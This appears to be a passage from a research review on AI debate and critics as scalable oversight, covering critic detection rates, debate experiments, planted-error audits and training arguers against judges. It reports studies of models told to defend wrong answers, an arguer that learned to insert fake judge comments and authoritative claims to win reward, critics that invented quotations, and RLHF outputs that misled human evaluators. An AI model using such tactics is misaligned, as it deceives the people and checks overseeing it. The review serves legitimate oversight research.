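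The survival rates are a better measure of the critic because they are calculated separately for right and wrong answers. The likelihood ratio, which is the survival rate of right answers divided by that of wrong ones, is about 12 for GPT-5.4-mini, 4.5 for Haiku and 1.5 for Flash-Lite. If each critic kept the same rates with an arguer that was right half the time, 92% of the answers that survived GPT-5.4-mini would be correct, compared with 82% for Haiku and 60% for Flash-Lite.

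These ratios are rough because they depend on a handful of wrong answers. GPT-5.4-mini passed two of 45 wrong answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 15%. Flash-Lite's figure is based on only eight wrong answers, too few to give a useful estimate of how often it misses errors.

The rates can also differ greatly for the same two models on the same questions. In another set of the researchers' results, 77% of Sonnet's answers survived Haiku's challenges. Of the survivors, 84.2% were correct, compared with 52.2% of the rest. The researchers did not publish separate survival rates for correct and wrong answers here, but the figures imply rates of about 84% and 52%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference from the 67% and 15% in the table, so something about the set-up had probably changed. The same calculation for GPT-5.4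 and GPT-5.4-mini gives 54% and 5%, in line with the table.

The critic's instructions can affect how many answers survive. In the weaker set of results, telling Haiku to challenge answers by default reduced the share of wrong answers that survived from 52% to about 33%, and the share of correct ones from 84% to 73%. The researchers also had Sonnet play both arguer and critic within a single response. It accepted every answer until they required it to make at least one challenge, and even then almost half of its wrong answers survived.

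A more persistent critic may be better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. When GPT-5.5-pro replaced Flash-Lite as Gemini 3.1 Pro's critic, the average exchange grew from 1.9 rounds to 14.3. Answers that survived were still 97.3% correct, but accuracy among those that didn't fell from 90.7% to 80%, which the researchers attribute to the longer questioning. Judging from the figures, however, both critics stopped just over 70% of wrong final answers. Accuracy among the rejected answers fell because GPT-5.5-pro passed more of the correct ones, about 78% compared with 58% for Flash-Lite. This version also allowed up to six attempts at each question, which may have given correct answers more chances to pass. Only about 14 of the final answers were wrong, so the result is weak evidence that persistence helps.

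For each of the three critics in the table, at least a third of the correct answers did not pass. The critics may have been right not to pass some of them, because an arguer can reach the right answer by a bad argument, and these experiments check only the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a debate about a mathematics problem in which the arguer found the right number and the critic accepted the most important step without verifying it. If a stricter critic had rejected that argument, a test of final answers would have counted the rejection as a mistake.

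### Comparison with repeated answers

A simpler way to test an answer is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers all match. The researchers collected eight answers from Sonnet to each GPQA question. All eight matched on 142 questions, and 130 of the unanimous answers (91.5%) were correct. When Haiku challenged answers by default, 129 survived, and 116 of those (89.9%) were correct.

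Neither method was clearly better. Requiring all eight repeated answers to agree passed 79% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones, while the exchange with Haiku passed 73% of correct answers and about 33% of wrong ones. Repeating the answer took eight model calls, and the exchange took about six on average.

But the two methods caught different errors. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 questions. Haiku's challenges eliminated eight of those answers, but also 27 of the 130 correct unanimous answers. Of the 107 answers that passed both tests, 96.3% were correct. Surviving the challenge therefore added some evidence beyond the model's consistency, although with only 12 unanimous mistakes it is hard to tell how much.

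### When the critic is out of its depth

The researchers repeated the experiment on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions much harder than GPQA's. Sonnet's first answer was right on 96. Haiku passed 24 of the 96 correct answers (25%) and 134 of the 417 wrong ones (32%).

Only 15.2% of the surviving answers were correct, 7.1 percentage points less than the rest. The 95% interval for this gap runs from −13.9 to +0.1 points, so the true gap could be about zero. Even then, survival would not have helped an observer judge whether an answer was right.

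The researchers suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. This could explain why wrong answers survived more often than on GPQA (15% in the table), but it doesn't explain why the survival rate for correct answers fell from 67% to 25%. If Haiku had simply accepted whatever it couldn't evaluate, more correct answers should have survived too.

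*Variation in Verification* (2025) offers a likely explanation for the second change. It found that harder problems mainly make AI critics worse at recognising correct answers and have no consistent effect on how well they catch wrong ones. Critics often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct answer because their own is wrong. On one group of hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved such a mistake. Haiku may have passed some wrong answers because it couldn't find the error, and rejected correct ones because it made errors of its own.

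A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions. With GPT-5.5 as arguer and Gemini 3.1 Pro as critic, 158 of 215 correct answers survived (73%), compared with 110 of 298 wrong ones (37%). Of the surviving answers, 59% were correct, compared with 31% of the rest, a large gap of 27.9 points. But correct answers were only about twice as likely to survive as wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.

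The results for this pair varied by subject. In mathematics, 76.7% of survivors were correct, compared with 27.6% of the rest. In engineering the pattern reversed, with five of the 16 survivors correct (31.2%) and five of the nine other answers (55.6%). But there were only 25 engineering questions, and three more correct survivors would have almost closed the gap.

A user who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when such a reversal is happening, and the proportion of answers that survive isn't a reliable guide. Haiku accepted 31% of all answers on Humanity's Last Exam, where its acceptance was worthless as evidence. GPT-5.4-mini accepted a larger share, 43%, on GPQA, where its acceptance was the strongest evidence in any of these experiments.

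### Deliberately wrong answers

In the experiments so far, the arguer defended the answer it had picked as best. Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku received its usual instructions, which did not mention the deception.

In one version, Sonnet chose a plausible wrong option and argued for it. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 answers, or 6.1%. In the other, the researchers also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and said that the critic was a smaller model. Haiku accepted 18 answers, or 9.1%, but the increase could be due to chance.

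Both rates are lower than the 15% survival rate for Sonnet's honest mistakes in the table. This doesn't show that Haiku is better at catching lies than mistakes, because the questions were different. Sonnet made honest mistakes on 47 questions that it found hard, and Haiku probably found many of them hard too. Sonnet had to lie about all 198 questions, including easy ones on which Haiku could recognise a wrong answer immediately.

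The two rates also aren't upper limits on how often a cleverer arguer could succeed. Suppose Haiku would always accept the wrong answer on the same 18 questions and never on the other 180. The average would still be 9.1%, but an arguer that discovered those 18 questions and lied only about them would succeed every time. It could also try different wrong options, or reuse the kinds of explanation that had worked before. Sonnet couldn't do any of this because, unlike an arguer trained against a critic, it didn't learn from Haiku's earlier verdicts.

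For the same reason, Haiku's acceptance can't raise the evidence value described earlier. That value requires a false-pass bound that holds whatever the arguer does, and Zhang and colleagues state that their two tests don't provide one.

### When a separate judge decides

Haiku could reject an answer itself, but a critic in a debate also has to convince a judge, who may be less capable than either debater. Studies in 2024 by Akbir Khan and colleagues and by Zachary Kenton and colleagues had found that debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines that case in more detail.

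The arguer writes a solution to a problem, and the critic says whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also assesses the solution after hearing only the arguer's defence. Some problems are programming tasks, whose solutions the researchers check with hidden tests. The others are ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

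The judge's score is the average of its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so it can't score well by accepting every solution. The table shows how much the critic raised that score. The other figures are calculated from the error rates the paper reports for full debates.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Likelihood ratio |
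| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 95% | 33% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 100% | 22% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 99% | 47% | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 95% | 42% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 89% | 43% | 2.1 |

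The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings. In the last two, any gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that they would probably have detected a gain of 3 to 5 points.

A large gain from debate doesn't necessarily make survival strong evidence. Claude had the largest gain because its judge accepted about 70% of wrong solutions after hearing only the arguer. The critic reduced this to 47%, but survival was still no stronger as evidence than with the gpt-oss models, whose critic hardly helped. The tasks were different, so this comparison doesn't show which models are better critics.

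According to the paper, debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone isn't enough to make debate help.

The first condition makes sense, since a judge has little to learn from a critic no better than itself. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic scored about the same as the judge did without a critic. The researchers also replaced the judge in the first pairing with a copy of the larger model that served as critic. The judge's score without a critic rose from 69 to 80, while its score with one stayed at about 84, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

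Part of the original gain came from the judge's instructions to distrust the arguer's defence and construct its own check. These instructions made the smaller Qwen judge do worse when there was no critic. With simpler instructions, the gain in this pairing was 7.3 points. The simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge do worse, with or without a critic, so there may be no wording that suits every model.

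### Whether the judge checks the critic's objection

For the second condition, the researchers examined how the judges reached their correct verdicts. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the full debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time when it read only the arguer's case, but 31% when it also read a critic's. It often summarised the critic's objection without testing it.

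In one programming problem, a critic's objection helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. It rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample cases, found that they worked and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a new case, saw the program fail and rejected it.

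In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly said that a program would give the wrong output when n was zero. The judge still accepted the program with 99% confidence, after writing out a table of test cases that wrongly listed zero as handled separately.

Judges can also see flaws that don't exist. In another debate, the arguer and the critic both correctly described a working program. The Qwen judge still rejected the program because of a bug that the previous line of code prevented.

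Even a judge that uses the critic well will usually miss the errors the critic misses. The Claude critic agreed with 24 of 47 wrong puzzle solutions, and the judge accepted 22. Across all five pairings, critics agreed with a wrong solution more often than they objected to a correct one.

These conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because the experiments covered just five pairings. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiments can't separate their effects. The judges that checked more were also mostly more capable models. The figures for checking come from Claude Opus's ratings of the transcripts, which no human confirmed. Still, the importance of the judge may help explain a result from Carro and colleagues, who ran five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. They found that debate helped people more consistently than it helped weaker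 models.

### Whether longer exchanges help

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the pairings where debate helped. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening objection did about as well as those who saw the whole debate, and their verdicts matched 94% to 99% of the time. So a solution that survived two rounds of argument was hardly more likely to be correct than one that survived a single objection.

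Debaters sometimes repeated themselves. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the arguer's grid as a 7 and called the solution impossible. The arguer quoted the row back correctly, but the critic still insisted on the 7. The debates were also short, and both sides spoke at the same time in each round, so neither could respond to the other until the next round. A longer exchange in which the critic follows up on each reply might reveal more. The paper also leaves open whether rebuttals are useful for training models.

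*VeRA* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from a longer process. It tested 195 proposed answers to 58 problems; 58 of the answers were correct and 137 were wrong. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted on average 52% of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones over three runs. A debate system accepted 64% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio rose from about 3 to about 29. The second figure is imprecise because each debate run accepted only two to four wrong answers.

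The debate system used up to 25 model calls for each answer, while the judge used one, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra computation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this possibility on programming problems by replacing the critic with a second arguer that wrote and defended its own solution. This didn't clearly improve the larger Qwen judge's score, and it lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points. At least on those problems, the judge needed a critic to look for flaws.

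## Experiments in which arguments are optimized against the critic

Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend wrong answers but gave it no chance to learn which ones Haiku would accept. An arguer that can learn this may lower a critic's detection rate even if the critic stays the same. Suppose a critic catches 90% of an arguer's flawed arguments, and the 10% it misses all contain the same kind of confident shortcut. If the arguer learns to use that shortcut in half of its flawed arguments, the detection rate falls to 50%.

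Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, each answer is scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a fallible judge assigns the scores, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Survival is also weaker evidence when an arguer writes many drafts and submits the best one, as the earlier calculation showed. Training can weaken the evidence further, because a trick learned on one question may work on the next.

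### Training against a judge alone

Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. The trained model's reward was the share of eight verdicts that went in its favor. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

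With no critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions, while the arguer's accuracy rose at first and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. If p is the share of solutions that are correct, a is the share the judge accepts, and s<sub>c</sub> and s<sub>w</sub> are the survival rates of correct and wrong solutions, then:

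MCC = (s<sub>c</sub> − s<sub>w</sub>) × √[p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))]

Suppose 75% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.6, and 90% of the accepted solutions are correct. Now suppose training makes the solutions more convincing but no more accurate, so that the judge accepts 98% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts about 94% of all solutions, up from 75%, but the MCC falls to 0.32 and only 79% of the accepted solutions are correct.

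The arguer learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Although nobody had retrained the judge, it checked later solutions more superficially, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

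Testing the arguer on new problems does not remove this effect, since Kenton and colleagues took these measurements on problems they had kept out of training. When they trained on only a fifth of the data, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas each problem may need different mathematics.

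### Training with a critic

In the main experiment, the same model also learned to act as a critic. It wrote an objection to each solution, and the judge read both. The critic's reward was one minus the arguer's. With the critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and the arguer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
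| Judge who also reads a critic's objection | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. They think it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. Without known correct answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

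Some of the delay in reward hacking may be due to slower learning. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the arguer to write solutions. But the critic also seems to have affected what the arguer learned. Late in training, the arguer still took shortcuts in its solutions and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it no longer wrote the fake comments.

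The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. Its MCC held up best when the arguer could answer the critic's objection, less well when there was only the objection, and worst when there was neither. With the usual judge, a rebuttal made no difference, as in most of the untrained debates. So a second round of argument may add to the evidence when the judge can't check much alone, even though many of these rebuttals contained accusations and words in all capitals.

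### When defeat stops being informative

The researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded for winning. Its agreement was a useful sign at first, but its objections became less informative once it objected to almost everything. Rewards also influenced the arguer more than its instructions did. When the researchers told the arguer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak.

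Some of the trained critic's objections pointed out steps that the arguer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. With the weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. At first, the critic won so often by writing at length that losing to it revealed almost nothing about an argument. Kenton and colleagues then capped its word count, which made defeat informative again.

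Improving the critic's ability to spot errors may not solve this problem, because a critic can recognize a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers kept the arguer fixed and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so itself, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

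A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, had a less encouraging result. The arguer became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to make spurious objections that persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy. The starting model had already largely mastered them, and they believe the researchers therefore restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. This explanation makes sense, because a critic that is rarely given wrong solutions has to defeat right ones to win often. But Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and capped the critic's word count, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much the difficulty of the problems mattered.

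Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had earlier found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training debaters made a judge more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half of these answers were wrong. Their result shows that training can make debates more informative, but it doesn't show what happens when an arguer can choose whichever answer is easiest to convince the judge of.

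### Selecting arguments without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, optimized arguments by choosing among drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, which involved programming, proofs in Lean, and visual puzzles. It also wrote 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions of the experiment, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

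The researchers could vary how strongly they selected for the judge's approval. Suppose someone draws n times at random from N drafts, with replacement, and keeps the draft with the highest score. If r is a draft's rank, with r = N for the highest score, the probability of keeping that draft is:

(r/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>

With 50 drafts, the judge's favorite has a 2% chance of selection if n is 1, and an 18% chance if n is 10.

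On the programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge scored highly raised the judge's approval rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so optimizing against a judge doesn't always do harm. The result depends on whether the judge tends to give its highest scores to correct solutions.

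Choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy overall. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that averaging the judge's scores over the extra critiques helped much more. This may be because the critique that lowers the judge's score the most isn't always the most accurate.

One of the group's examples shows how a critique can persuade the judge with bad reasoning. A program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1) for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a network of N arms, each M steps long, starting from the center. One critique failed to find a counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tried N = 2 and M = 1, for which the formula gives 6, and claimed that the right answer was 4. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. The program was wrong, but the right answer is 5, because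 it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that an ordinary critic, following instructions, is enough. But Kenton and colleagues found that training against a fixed critic worked no better than using none, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the arguer. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment used selection, which can only pick from the drafts Sonnet already produces for a given problem, whereas training can teach an arguer a trick that works on the same critic repeatedly. Arcadia Alignment also had Sonnet write without private reasoning, so it sometimes listed several false objections before reaching a real one. Arcadia Alignment cautions that better critics might help under stronger optimization or on harder problems.

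They also point out that an arguer can improve even if the judge does not, as long as the judge's scores favor correct solutions on average. This could explain why accuracy rose in the concurrent experiment while the verdicts got worse. So an arguer's improvement during training doesn't show that surviving rebuttal is still good evidence.

### When training doesn't work

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long reading passages. In this game, the critic estimates the probability of each of the arguer's sub-claims. The critic's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the arguer hardly changed. In a sample debate, the arguer's sub-claims were only loosely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the critic gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

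Guan and Hou conclude that the game's theoretical incentives don't reliably lead to strategies that models can learn. Their experiment is a weak test of this conclusion, though it may be right. The models had between one and eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the debates were short. In the main run, the researchers updated the arguer at most about 20 times, once every five rounds. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, which the game is meant to handle. Since the arguer never learned to beat the critic, we can learn little from these results about what an argument's survival would show if it had. The results do suggest that the capable critic in the theoretical proof may be hard to train in practice.

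### Human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could have similar effects on people. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. The training rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgment. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs before and after training.

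| Task | Source of reward | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading questions | Model trained on evaluations of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. Even if evaluators had accepted every correct program, their approval could have multiplied the odds of a program being correct by at most 3.4 before training and 2.1 afterwards. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

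The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, a program that survived the evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, though an evaluator's test could expose its error more easily.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this by making the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't repeat all three, so this doesn't settle whether ordinary training makes models more misleading. But the percentages in the table are not reliable estimates of how much ordinary training weakens human judgment.

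### Retraining the critic

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make a critic harder to fool by retraining it. Their critic, a small language model that also acted as judge, scored solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They rewarded one arguer for correct solutions that the critic scored highly, and another for wrong solutions that it scored highly. In each round, they trained a new critic on solutions from earlier rounds and then trained both arguers against it.

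In the first few rounds, the deceptive arguer eventually produced wrong solutions that scored as well as the honest arguer's correct ones, so the critic's score no longer distinguished them. In later rounds, the deceptive arguer needed more training to find such solutions. After the first round, no deceptive arguer the researchers tried learned to reliably fool a critic a hundredth of its size within 8,000 training steps. Some could still fool critics a thousandth of their size until round four.

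A critic as large as the arguer did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that an arguer similar to the critic can predict its mistakes more easily, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. If they are right, a copy of the arguer may be a bad critic, even if it is more capable than a smaller model.

As the arguers' training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the honest arguer's solutions but less accurate on the deceptive arguer's. The decline comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If the decline holds up, training an arguer against one critic can also make it better at fooling another, so a new critic may not provide a fully independent test. The deceptive solutions also went from containing several obvious mistakes to containing a single subtle one.

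The honest arguer solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to get the right answer solved 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a critic could check it. This system got 56.9% of problems right, almost the same as the solver alone, while their version of the older method got 22.3%. Their deceptive model also needed more training to fool the critic in the second round than in the first. They didn't test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily.

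### What to report when an argument survives

Anyone who reports that an argument survived a critic should say whether the arguer was trained on that critic's verdicts or the verdicts were used to choose among its drafts. Training on a similar critic matters too, because some tricks work on both. If none of this happened, the critic's detection rate on the arguer's ordinary mistakes may still apply. Otherwise, the rate must be measured again on flawed arguments that the arguer produced after the training or selection.

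The report should also say how many attempts the arguer had, including drafts of this argument and any training against the critic. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a critic that an arguer couldn't fool in 1,000 training steps might still have been fooled after 8,000. A critic's resistance to one arguer is therefore little evidence that it would resist an arguer with much more training.

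## Ways to estimate how strong a critic is

The most direct way to estimate a critic's detection rate is to give it documents with known flaws and count how many it finds. When nobody knows where the flaws are, testers can compare what several critics found, check whether more effort turns up more flaws, or rate critics by their results against particular arguers. All of these methods can make a critic look better than it is.

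### Planted errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all too new for the AI reviewers to have seen in training. They made three altered copies of each paper and put four errors in each copy: a misreported citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a more general problem such as a contradiction. Across a paper's three copies, each kind of error appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. One subtle error changed the top of a range in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35 but left 0.34 in the rest of the paper. A blatant one changed the number of dwarf galaxies from 14 to 140. The machine learning papers contained 180 errors and the astrophysics papers 177, because one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical mistakes.

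Twelve AI reviewers wrote reports on the papers. Three language models from different companies then voted on whether each report had found each error. In the table, short instructions are a single sentence asking for a referee report, and detailed instructions are almost 6,000 words on what to check and how.

| Reviewer | Errors found in astrophysics | Errors found in machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
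| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| PaperAudit-Bench | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short instructions | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short instructions | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short instructions | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

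The first two reviewers are small models trained specifically to review papers. Skepthical, built by Zubeldia and colleagues, combines several models with software that checks calculations, and reads the cited papers.

Knowing that "an AI reviewer found nothing wrong" is almost useless unless you also know which reviewer it was. With the same short instructions, GPT-5.5 found at least five times as many errors as Gemini.

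A single critic can also be much better at finding some kinds of flaws than others. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it had detailed instructions, but only 27% of the citation errors. Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones, though the two small models missed more than 95% of even the blatant ones. The three strongest reviewers found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

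Some of the subtle errors were only typos, which wouldn't defeat an argument. Reviewers found these typos more often than some supposedly clearer errors, such as a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results, so the overall detection rates partly measure proofreading.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted 713 errors in machine learning papers, each of which invalidated one of the paper's main claims, and asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain a serious error. The best model, GPT 5, included the planted error in its first ten passages 39.1% of the time. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 papers, each with one logical error planted by Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych. Its own reviewer mentioned the error in 27% of cases, and the best alternative did so in 21%.

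*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports the lowest detection rates. Two models that can read both text and images found 12.1% of 145 planted errors. The rate rose to 22.2% when the models were instructed to compare the abstract's numbers with the tables and the text's claims with the figures. Supplying the figures made the models find fewer errors and give higher scores.

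These lower rates don't show that important errors are harder to find than typos. The FLAWS models were from 2025, ProReviewer is a small model, and both of Alharbi's reviewers are weaker than the leading systems in the table. The studies also counted detections differently. Each rate applies only to the critics and errors tested, so averaging the rates wouldn't describe any particular critic.

### How people do

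Medical journals have run similar tests on human reviewers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues report sending 420 reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 who returned a report commented on about two of the weaknesses on average.

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three clinical trial reports. They asked 607 reviewers to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, depending on the paper, so they missed about seven in ten.

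These are rates per error, so a reviewer is much more likely to catch at least one error in a paper with many than in a paper with only one. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of catching each of nine errors, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the paper contained only one of those errors, it would get past the reviewer 71% of the time.

Some reviewers were also probably much better than others. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 1.4 errors, but it was 1.9 for the paper with the lowest average. The average is therefore a poor guide to how good any one reviewer is.

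The human reviewers were writing general assessments, often in their spare time, so their results don't show that current AI systems find more errors than an expert who is deliberately looking for them.

### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose a critic catches all 60 planted errors in a test. A critic that misses 5% of such errors would still get a perfect score in about one test in 20, since 0.95<sup>60</sup> is about 0.046. At 95% confidence, the perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5%. In the earlier odds calculation, with a 5% miss rate, survival multiplies the odds that an argument is unflawed by at most 20, so this test can't justify a larger increase.

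If a critic catches all n planted errors, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 errors, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures assume the errors are independent. Errors in the same paper may not be, because some papers are harder to follow than others.

Dividing the errors into types leaves few of each. With short instructions, GPT-5.5 found all 15 blatant numerical errors in the machine learning papers, but this is compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which language models found 7 of 13 planted errors, so the true detection rate could have been anywhere from about 25% to 81%.

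Mistakes in the scoring add to the uncertainty. A researcher on Zubeldia's team checked 132 of the models' scoring decisions for one paper, without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had credited a reviewer with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed. The published rates may therefore be a little too high.

### Planted and natural errors

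A critic may be better at finding planted errors than the errors people actually make. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the same AI reviewer on both. They had a language model map how the statements in each of 257 papers supported one another, and used the maps to plant 1,164 contradictions. Some contradicted a paper's main claims, while others affected only minor details. At least one of the reviewer's four reports caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims.

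They then gave the reviewer papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. It identified the exact error in 16% of them and raised a similar problem in 26%. The other three review systems also did worse on the real errors.

The planted errors may have been easier to spot because of how they read. In a sample of 50, human raters thought 34% didn't fit the neighboring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

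But the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine learning papers. Some of the withdrawal notes were also vague. One gave a flaw in Lemma 9 as the reason, and the AI reviewer had written that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established", but the scorer didn't count this as an exact match. The large gap is good reason to distrust a rate measured on planted errors, though we can't use it to work out how much to subtract.

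Planted errors may not be an adequate substitute for natural ones, even when the two closely match. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes planted errors that covered nearly all the mistakes a model made in multiplication, often at similar rates. Training on them still failed to teach models to correct themselves. The study tested training rather than critics, but it suggests that a model can learn to handle planted errors without getting better at noticing its own.

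Natural errors have their own bias, because testers can use only errors that someone eventually found. A collection of withdrawn papers leaves out flaws that no one has found yet, which may be the hardest to find.

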